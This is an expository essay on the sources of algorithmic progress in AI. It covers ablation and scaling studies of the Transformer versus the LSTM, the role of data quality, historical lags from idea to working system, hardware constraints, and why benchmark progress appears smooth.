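Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the innovations more directly by training models with and without them, a method called ablation. They started from a tiny modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

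| Change | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's computation instead of after | Keeps the numbers in the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the values inside each layer | 1.17 |
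| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | A simpler way of normalising | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Sets how fast the parameters change over a run | Under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the gains overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four components set back to their early versions. The modern Transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as this one, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a kind of network many language models used before 2017, which processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times. Their explanation is that an old part may work worse in a new design than in its original one. If so, combining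 the published gains from individual ideas will exaggerate how much small ideas have contributed.

Gundlach and colleagues then included rough published estimates for three things they hadn't tested: better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold, still about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

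### How one idea's gain grows with compute

To find the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and recorded the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss to remove the part that no model can eliminate, since text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

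The two Transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the later components reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale tested. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute.

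The size of this effect follows from the two power laws. Suppose the old method's loss, after the subtraction, is aC^(−α), where C is its training compute, and the new method's is a′C^(−α′). To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs some other amount C′, such that aC^(−α) = a′C′^(−α′). Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives

gain = C ÷ C′ = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′).

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with C for as long as the power laws hold. Gundlach and colleagues report a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and a′ = 86.2 and α′ = 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The first factor is then about 0.00024 and the exponent of C is about 0.28. For an LSTM trained with 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the gain is about 15, so a Transformer could match that LSTM with about 10¹⁶ FLOP.

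In practice, developers spend their compute on the Transformer. Measured against that compute, the gain grows faster, as C′ to the power α′/α − 1, or about 0.39. The table uses the same rounded figures, and every row below the first is far outside the range of the experiments.

| Compute spent on the Transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
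| 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 90 |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²² | 540 |
| 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

Suppose a developer adopts the Transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP, makes no further algorithmic improvements, and quadruples its training compute every year. Its efficiency gain over the LSTM starts at 90-fold, rises by 71% a year, and reaches about 1,300-fold after five years. On a graph, this looks like steady innovation, although the only innovation came at the start. The training compute of notable models did grow about fourfold a year, so steady growth in compute may explain much of the steady progress that Ho and colleagues measured.

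The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes about 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, it is always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much efficiency developers would lose if nobody had invented the Transformer, and that loss grows as they train larger models. Finding out whether new ideas are still arriving requires comparing each model with the best recent method, because efficiency relative to an old method can grow exponentially even when nobody improves on the current one.

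Scale dependence also makes it hard to recognise a large idea early. If the two fitted curves are extended to lower compute, they cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the LSTM would be the better choice. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could do worse than its rivals in every test a laboratory can afford and still do better with more compute. Even if researchers were interested in such an idea from the start, its importance would become clear only once they had enough compute.

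### Adding up the gains to 2023

The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identify is a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of it on the model. With 100 times the compute, a developer following their rule would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow about equally, which means roughly tenfold each in this example. Under the old rule, the model becomes increasingly too large for its training text as compute grows, so the gain from switching grows too. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (their figure for a 2023 training run), and 7-fold at 10²³ FLOP. They caution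 that nobody knows which rule many of the historical models followed. Some of this gain also comes from correcting a mistake, since later researchers traced the 2020 rule partly to experiments on models that were too small.

Extrapolated to 2023, the pieces combine as follows:

| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
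| Rebalancing from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included, such as normalisation and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a log scale. The 352 is lower than you would expect from the earlier table because it applies to an early Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule. The gains from rebalancing and later components appear in the rows below.

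These are shares of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, which is 6.5 times smaller than the gain Ho and colleagues estimated. If 22,000 is the right total and many small ideas make up the difference, the Transformer's share falls to 59%, still more than all the other ideas combined, and the two scale-dependent changes together supply 72%.

The Transformer's gain was also smaller when it was new. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for the compute levels of 2017, somewhat above earlier estimates. At one halving every eight months, that equals about four years of progress, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. It would equal more years if progress before 2017 was slower, as the data of Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest. On a logarithmic scale, the initial 77-fold gain alone is 43% of a 22,000-fold improvement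 in methods, well above Christiano's 10% for big jumps. Its share falls to 18% if the millionfold growth in compute also counts as progress.

### Extrapolation and tuning

These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer tested took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the 2023 figures assume about 65,000 times as much. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but this only shows that the curves fit well where there are data. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain changes if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25% larger or smaller. When they hold the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. When they instead hold the power law's coefficient fixed, which also changes the losses they measured, it ranges from 17 to over two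 million. The two scale-dependent changes still supply most of the gain in all these variants, so the claim that a few ideas dominate is much better supported than the figure of 3,360.

Both versions of the check assume that the LSTM really does scale worse than the Transformer, and the evidence for that depends on how well the experimenters tuned the LSTM. They used a single layer because two layers did worse at the smallest and largest sizes they compared, and they switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it hurt the results. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each design. But researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. If better settings made the LSTM's curve as steep as the Transformer's, the gain would stay near the levels seen in the experiments, and most of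 the 352-fold gain would disappear.

Earlier work gives mixed support. Two studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, from 2017 and 2022, found that the choice of architecture hardly changes the exponent, while a 2021 study of speech found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. The experiments may also have favoured the LSTM by using passages of only 128 tokens. Ho and colleagues note that the Transformer's advantage may be larger on passages of more than a thousand.

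The Transformer also counts as a single idea in the 72% figure. The experiments compare the two complete designs, so they do not show which part of the Transformer makes its curve steeper.

The 22,000-fold estimate has its own problems, so it is a poor check on the extrapolation. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that Ho and colleagues could not observe all of a model's algorithmic quality, and that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on that quality. For example, a developer with an unusually good method might give it a larger training run. The fitted formula then cannot properly separate the effect of the method from the effect of the compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this could lower the estimated gain about tenfold, to roughly 2,200-fold. That is less than the 3,360-fold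 gain they account for, so there would be no unexplained gain to attribute to small ideas.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training text. They thought better text might have contributed a factor of up to three, but considered the evidence too uncertain to include in the total. Others believe it contributed much more. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever remains after accounting for compute. The method Ho and colleagues used cannot distinguish better text from better use of the same text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) also suggests that most of the measured progress may be due to data quality, and that much of the efficiency gain may come from scaling up a few scale-dependent changes.

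Patel and Han tested the role of data in September 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for replacing the recipe. The 2019 text comes from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text comes from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

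Every recipe in this experiment is a Transformer, so it cannot test the switch to the Transformer, the largest gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. The results do match their finding that later changes to the design save little compute at small scale. Patel and Han describe the gains from changing the text and the recipe as mostly independent, but the gains overlap here. Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain, while changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

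If better data contributed a full factor of 12 on top of the 3,360, the total becomes about 40,000. The Transformer's share then falls from 72% to 55%, and the share of the two scale-dependent changes falls from 88% to 68%. The adjustment is crude because the two experiments cover different years and different amounts of compute. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text and benefit from having more of it. They think newer recipes are valuable mainly because they make large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, and this benefit cannot be measured in small experiments. Still, the gain from data seems to have come from repeated rounds of collecting and filtering, which is much closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

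*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is harder to reconcile with a small role for later ideas, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and so none of the gain came from replacing LSTMs. Part of the difference may be a matter of definition, since training time can fall through better use of the chips without any saving in FLOP. The period also includes three years that Gundlach and colleagues did not study. Even so, 700 is far above the factor of 15 that Patel and Han measured, and it may reflect what many people can achieve when they all work on the same small target.

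### Whether growing compute selected the ideas

If the largest ideas help only when compute also grows, progress in methods could slow down when compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas. In the conventional one, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute, so a better algorithm always helps. In their extreme alternative, capability equals min(A, T) × T. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000, compared with 1,000 if A had stayed at 10. Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the conventional formula is wrong, which seems too strong for a result that depends on such small models.

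Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) draws more cautious conclusions. It treats scale dependence as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail if compute keeps growing. It finds only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to how much is still to come.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the causation may be reversed, with researchers developing methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than anyone owned, and they couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing for a long time, they might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. On this view, the history of language models mostly reflects which ideas were worth looking for and understates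 how much progress is possible with a fixed amount of compute.

The 700-fold reduction at GPT-2's level gives this suggestion some support, since that target stayed the same while the largest developers' budgets grew. The small-scale experiments are evidence against it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain from better algorithms may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. But they measured the field's standard methods, which researchers mostly hadn't designed for that scale. A fairer test would compare the best past and present methods developed specifically for small budgets.

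## How long an idea takes to become a working version

In the 2021 thread, a commenter proposed tracking a technology by its maturity as well as by date. On this scale, a theoretical idea becomes a proof of concept when someone shows that it works at all, usually on a small or simplified task. It then beats existing methods in the laboratory, and finally becomes a commercial product. A working version only has to compete with existing methods, so it appears at or just before the laboratory stage.

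Christiano had described deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as "currently useless for virtually all tasks", though he expected it to overtake people and other software fairly soon. The commenter replied that it had already overtaken other methods in the laboratory, even if not yet commercially. The commenter also doubted that an AI system must be commercially mature before it becomes dangerous, because much of the work on a product goes into its interface and its connections to other software.

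The same idea can be at different stages for different tasks, and its starting date can be debatable, as it is for radix sorting. Saying that an idea took twenty years therefore means little unless the writer names the task and the stages at which the count starts and ends.

### Convolutional networks, 1982 to 2012

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so it can recognise a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces deep convolutional networks to Fukushima and Miyake in 1982. It dates backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce a network's error, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues combined the two in a network of about 1,000 neurons that learned to read digits from 7,291 small grey-scale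 images.

That was a proof of concept, and a product followed within nine years. LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner (1998) describe a cheque reader built on convolutional networks that was already reading several million cheques a day. But convolutional networks did not beat the best existing methods at recognising ordinary objects in photographs until 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. That was at least fourteen years after they became a commercial product for reading cheques.

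| Starting point | Years to the cheque reader (1998 at the latest) | Years to AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the network, 1982 | 16 | 30 |
| Design combined with backpropagation, 1989 | 9 | 23 |
| Release of CUDA, 2007 | – | 5 |
| Completion of ImageNet, 2009 | – | 3 |
| Start of work on AlexNet, 2011 | – | 1 |

The last three rows come from *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history by the Computer History Museum. CUDA is a system for programming Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs) to do general calculations, which gave researchers cheap access to the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li started in 2006, against conventional wisdom, and finished with the help of paid online workers. It was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier image collection.

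AlexNet also used some newer ideas, such as dropout, but the delay was probably due more to a lack of attention than to a lack of ideas. AI researchers had largely rejected neural networks by the early 1970s, and cognitive scientists revived them in the 1980s. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs by Dan Cireşan and others in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests. The contests used smaller datasets, and the results did not change the field. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

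Once the chips and the images existed, the remaining work needed few people and little equipment. Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student in Toronto, persuaded fellow student Alex Krizhevsky, who had already written GPU code for convolutional networks, to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining a network on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house.

AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the ImageNet contest images in 2012, while the best entrants had mislabelled 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this three years ahead of the previous trend on the plain error rate, four years ahead on its logarithm and six years ahead on its reciprocal. On the plain scale, AlexNet's drop of 9.4 points equals 3.9 years of progress at the previous rate of 2.4 points a year, which leaves about three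 after subtracting the year that passed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* uses an error rate of 15.3% for AlexNet, from a version trained with extra images. With that figure, the jumps would be about three, five and seven years.

None of these reaches ten years, but the test was hard to pass. On the plain error rate, a ten-year discontinuity was impossible, since eleven years' progress at 2.4 points a year would have taken the error below zero. On the logarithmic and reciprocal scales, AlexNet would have needed error rates of about 9.7% and 13.3% to reach ten years. The trend also rests on a single year-to-year change, so the result is weak evidence on whether AlexNet was an unusual advance. It does show that an idea can take decades to succeed, reorganise a field within a few years of doing so, and still produce only a modest jump on the graph.

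### From attention to GPT-3, 2014 to 2020

Early translation networks turned a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention, which weighted every word of the original sentence by how much the network should use it in producing the next word of the translation. Google put a network with attention into its translation service in 2016, only about two years later.

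Google's system still used LSTMs. The Transformer, published in June 2017, dropped their word-by-word processing and relied on attention to connect words, so training could handle a whole passage in parallel. It also depended on supporting ideas that had appeared in the meantime, including residual connections (2015) and layer normalisation (2016). The first Transformer paper reported record scores in translation, so for that task the public saw no lag between the idea and a version that beat existing methods.

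*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that training all the models in the Transformer paper took a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. At its full rated speed, the machine would need about five and a half days to do this. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 8,000 times as much, which would have taken the same machine more than a century.

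GPT-3 could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without separate training for each. Most of the three years between the Transformer and GPT-3 went into compute and engineering. Developers had to spread a training run over far more chips, and Barnett's list of innovations includes three methods for doing so that appeared between November 2018 and October 2019. They also had to collect much more text and decide that such a large run was worth the money, which OpenAI did after training two smaller models in 2018 and 2019. The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM also seems to grow with compute, so part of its value didn't yet exist in 2017.

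### Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2022 to 2025

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and rewarding good results. For reasoning, this roughly means that the model writes out its steps on, say, a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. In March 2022 Zelikman and colleagues tried a simple version called STaR. They had a model generate explanations, kept those that ended in the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. On a set of common-sense questions, the model did about as well as one thirty times larger.

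OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, two and a half years after STaR. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, publishing the model and a description of its training. DeepSeek was therefore at most four months behind o1's release. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, DeepSeek had used an earlier version of R1 to help train another model, DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024.

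OpenAI has not published a full account of what it did before o1, so any explanation of the two and a half years is partly a guess. The main obstacle was more likely the quality of the underlying model than the compute needed for reasoning training, which Epoch AI thinks added less than 20% to the compute already used on these models. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a batch of sixteen attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct solution, compared with 81% for a model that succeeds once in ten tries. A batch without a correct solution gives the training nothing to reward, so the same method can be nearly useless on one generation of models and effective on the next. Developers also needed large collections of problems with checkable answers.

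Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much reasoning training helped by comparing o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. They fitted a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models to their pretraining compute, the compute spent on the initial training on large amounts of text. Based on this curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Across three benchmarks, and in a similar comparison of two Claude models from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about ten.

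A tenfold gain equals a little over two years of progress in methods, at one halving every eight months. Ho and Berg think it is plausibly larger than the Transformer's gain, at least on these benchmarks. That depends on the estimate used for the Transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues give a much larger gain, 77-fold, for 2017.

In the Claude comparison, only about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the training. The rest came from letting the model think for longer, which made its output 10 to 20 times as long and each answer more expensive. The comparison also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. About 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had data showed essentially no improvement. Gains were small on a benchmark of guessing where a photograph was taken and on another of creative writing. Ho and Berg suspect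 that gains are largest where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

Within about a year of o1, reasoning training became central to how OpenAI builds models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports clear gains from o1 to o3, the next model in the series, and discusses how much further the approach can scale.

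### Waiting for data or for hardware

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross suggests that the timing of major AI breakthroughs depends mostly on when data becomes available. He compares the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset for six well-known successes.

| Year | Breakthrough | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 10 | 3 |
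| 1997 | Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov | 14 | 6 |
| 2005 | Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | 17 | 0 |
| 2011 | Watson's victory at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 20 | 1 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet's near-human classification of objects | 25 | 4 |
| 2015 | DeepMind's human-level play at 29 Atari games | 23 | 2 |
| | Average | 18 | Under 3 |

Subtracting the ages from the dates puts all six algorithms between 1983 and 1992. Either that decade produced an unusual number of good ideas, or Wissner-Gross traced each system back to a recognised ancestor and ignored what researchers added later. He describes five of the six systems as using "a variant" of the old algorithm, and the changes may have mattered as much as the original. The lag for reasoning models is two and a half years if counted from STaR, but his method would count from REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm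 published in 1992, and give a lag of 32 years.

The datasets would also be recent even if they hadn't caused the results. DeepMind could not have matched people on a collection of Atari games before someone assembled it. Once programs do well on a benchmark, researchers move to a harder one, so a celebrated result is usually on a fairly new test. And the six examples are all successes, so they leave out any large datasets that led to nothing.

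AlexNet fits his pattern well, since its algorithm was 23 years old and its dataset was three years old. But every team in the 2010 and 2011 contests also had ImageNet, and the best systems made only marginal progress. The Transformer reverses the order, because it set its translation records on a standard dataset from 2014, three years older than the algorithm.

Wissner-Gross also predicted that, with the right training text, the algorithms and hardware of the time might be enough for machines to write long creative works or pass standardised exams within a few years. Language models now do both. The training text was essential, but the models also used a newer architecture and far more compute.

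Hooker emphasises hardware, and uses the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which involves many simple operations that can run in parallel. An ordinary processor (CPU) handles complicated instructions well but fetches data from memory through a narrow channel, so training a network with many layers was impractical. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Researchers had called for parallel hardware in the early 1980s, but that decade's specialised machines and the main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, mostly suited the logic-based AI then in fashion.

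This explains why AlexNet took so long better than data alone does, though the cheque reader shows that 1990s hardware was enough for small images. It also helps explain why the Transformer succeeded so quickly, since its parallel design suited GPUs that developers already owned, while the LSTM's step-by-step processing did not.

Hooker's explanation is hard to test, as she admits, because nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware. Her best candidate for an idea that hardware is now holding back is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and similar chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, an alternative way of generating text that might be better in the long run but lacks efficient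 hardware. Hardware may be holding these ideas back, or they may be worse than the alternatives.

Hooker also cites the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that a project succeeds only if everything it needs is in place. If that is right, Wissner-Gross and Hooker needn't disagree, since the missing part can change over time. In 1995, convolutional networks lacked the necessary chips and images. By 2010 both were available, but someone still had to combine them.

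### What it costs to find an idea

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. A quarter needed almost no FLOP, typically because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and so required only a short test, though often on many chips. About half would have been possible for researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

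The experiments are getting larger. Among innovations that used more than a trivial amount of compute, the FLOP used for each grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips account for just part of the increase. The largest entry, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3's entire training run. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. The growth may mean that good ideas now take more compute to find, or only that researchers use whatever compute they have. Barnett expects they could manage with less if they had to.

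These figures cover only successful experiments in published papers. They exclude failed attempts, earlier work an innovation built on, most later tests at larger scale, and anything companies kept secret. The resources needed for a first demonstration are therefore a poor guide to those needed for a competitive system, as the gap between the first Transformer experiments and GPT-3 shows.

### Whether software lags are short

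The commenter who proposed the maturity scale thought that the distance from idea to implementation is shorter in software than in other fields, because processors and operating systems handle many details. Barnett's dates support this to some extent. Of his 36 innovations, 21 date from 2022 or later, and the two models came out in July and December 2024, so more than half reached a leading open model in under three years. But most of them improve parts of a system that already worked, so developers had little else to change.

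The history of convolutional networks contradicts the commenter only if "implementation" includes everything an idea needs to compete. LeCun's team had a running program in 1989, and the wait until 2012 was mostly for chips, labelled images and interested researchers, not for programming. AI companies now have plenty of chips and data and many people looking for ideas to use them on, so an idea that suits this equipment could have a working version within months. An idea that needs a different kind of chip would take longer. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, and manufacturers build one only if they expect people to use it for more than three years.

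Some of the apparent drop in lags across the three cases, from 23 years to three or less, is an illusion, because recent ideas with long lags haven't worked yet and so aren't counted. Suppose that ideas always take between 1 and 20 years to work, with every lag equally likely. By 2026, all the ideas from 1990 have worked, after an average of 10.5 years. Of the ideas from 2022, only those with lags of four years or less have worked, after an average of 2.5 years.

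Any average of the time from idea to working version leaves out ideas that never work. Capsule networks are nine years old, and nobody knows whether to count them as slow or as failed. The successes people remember are also a biased sample, because a discovery that researchers ignored for decades makes a better story than one they adopted within a year. An unbiased estimate would have to start from a list of ideas compiled before anyone knew which would succeed.

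## Why task performance moves more smoothly than ideas

While one group turns an idea into a working version, others improve the same systems by buying more chips, collecting better text and removing small inefficiencies. A graph of task performance shows the combined effect of all this work, so an idea stands out only if its effect is large compared with that of everything else done in the same period.

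Suppose a hundred unrelated improvements together triple the best system's efficiency in an average year. Each adds about 1.1% on average, with a standard deviation equal to that average. The standard deviation of a sum of independent gains grows only with the square root of their number, so the yearly total, measured in logarithms, has a standard deviation of about 10% of its average. In roughly two years out of three, efficiency would therefore grow by a factor of between 2.7 and 3.3. If four larger improvements a year produced the same average growth, the standard deviation would be 50% of the average, and the range would be 1.7 to 5.2.

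Now add one large idea per decade to the hundred small improvements a year.

| Gain from the large idea | Years of ordinary progress gained at once | Share of the decade's logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 17% |
| 100-fold | 4.2 | 30% |
| 59,000-fold | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 12.6 | 56% |

To produce a ten-year discontinuity, an idea has to contribute as much progress as everything else in the decade combined. An idea that supplies almost a third of the decade's progress falls far short of that.

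Averaging over many insights does less to smooth progress if their sizes follow a power law with a heavy tail, as they might in Hanson's account. In a representative sample of a hundred insights, the largest supplies about 7% of the total gain when the exponent α is 2, and about 25% when it is 1.1. With ten thousand insights, the shares are about 0.7% and 12%. Christiano expects progress to be smoother in fields where many people work. This is a good argument if α is near 2, but if α is near 1.1, having a hundred times as many insights only halves the largest one's share.

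For performance to move smoothly, the gains from different ideas also have to be independent. A new generation of chips could make several shelved ideas practical in the same year, and performance would then jump even though no single idea added much.

### Benchmarks that reward small steps

Researchers' habits make measured progress smoother still. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt notes that the best results on ImageNet improved quite smoothly for about seven years. He could list only about ten important advances behind this improvement, besides minor changes to training and more compute. One was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training. Removing it from later models would make them much worse, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

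Greenblatt argues that task performance moves more smoothly because researchers need to beat the record to publish and have little reason to go on once they have. The same paper, by Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy (2015), also reported that batch normalisation let a network reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. The idea therefore greatly reduced the training needed but improved the record only slightly. Greenblatt acknowledges that researchers sometimes beat a record by a wide margin because it is easy, as seems to have happened with residual connections.

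The choice of benchmark has a similar effect. Researchers learn little about their progress from a test on which every system scores zero or every system scores 99%, so the benchmarks they use for years are mostly ones on which steady progress is possible. A commenter under Greenblatt's post noted that ImageNet had already stopped being one of these. Accuracy was above 90% and some of the labels were wrong, so the remaining differences meant little. The commenter saw the real progress in models that did well on ImageNet without having trained on it.

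Other commenters doubted that any of this makes a jump just before transformative AI less likely. One argued that the first few innovations in a technology tend to be more abrupt than later ones. The steps that led to the first aeroplane able to fly more than a few kilometres were discontinuous, while airliners now improve modestly from year to year. The early steps towards transformative AI could be just as abrupt if it starts a new technology, but they are already over if it comes from scaling up deep learning. Greenblatt added that researchers might not explore the space of possible discoveries efficiently, so a simple and powerful one could still turn up late.

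The argument from incentives weakens the evidence for smooth progress but provides no evidence of jumps. It explains how a large idea can appear in performance records as a series of small improvements. The next large idea might instead cause a visible jump in performance if its discoverers want the best possible system and not just a publishable one.

### When a score jumps and the skill does not

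A score can also rise abruptly while the skill behind it improves steadily. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The table shows a system whose rate of mistakes halves every year.

| Year | Success per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
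|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 11% | About 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 94% | 53% |

Someone who tests only the long task sees almost no progress for two years and then rapid improvement. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never corrects one. A system that learns to check its work could improve on long tasks much faster than its success rate per step implies.

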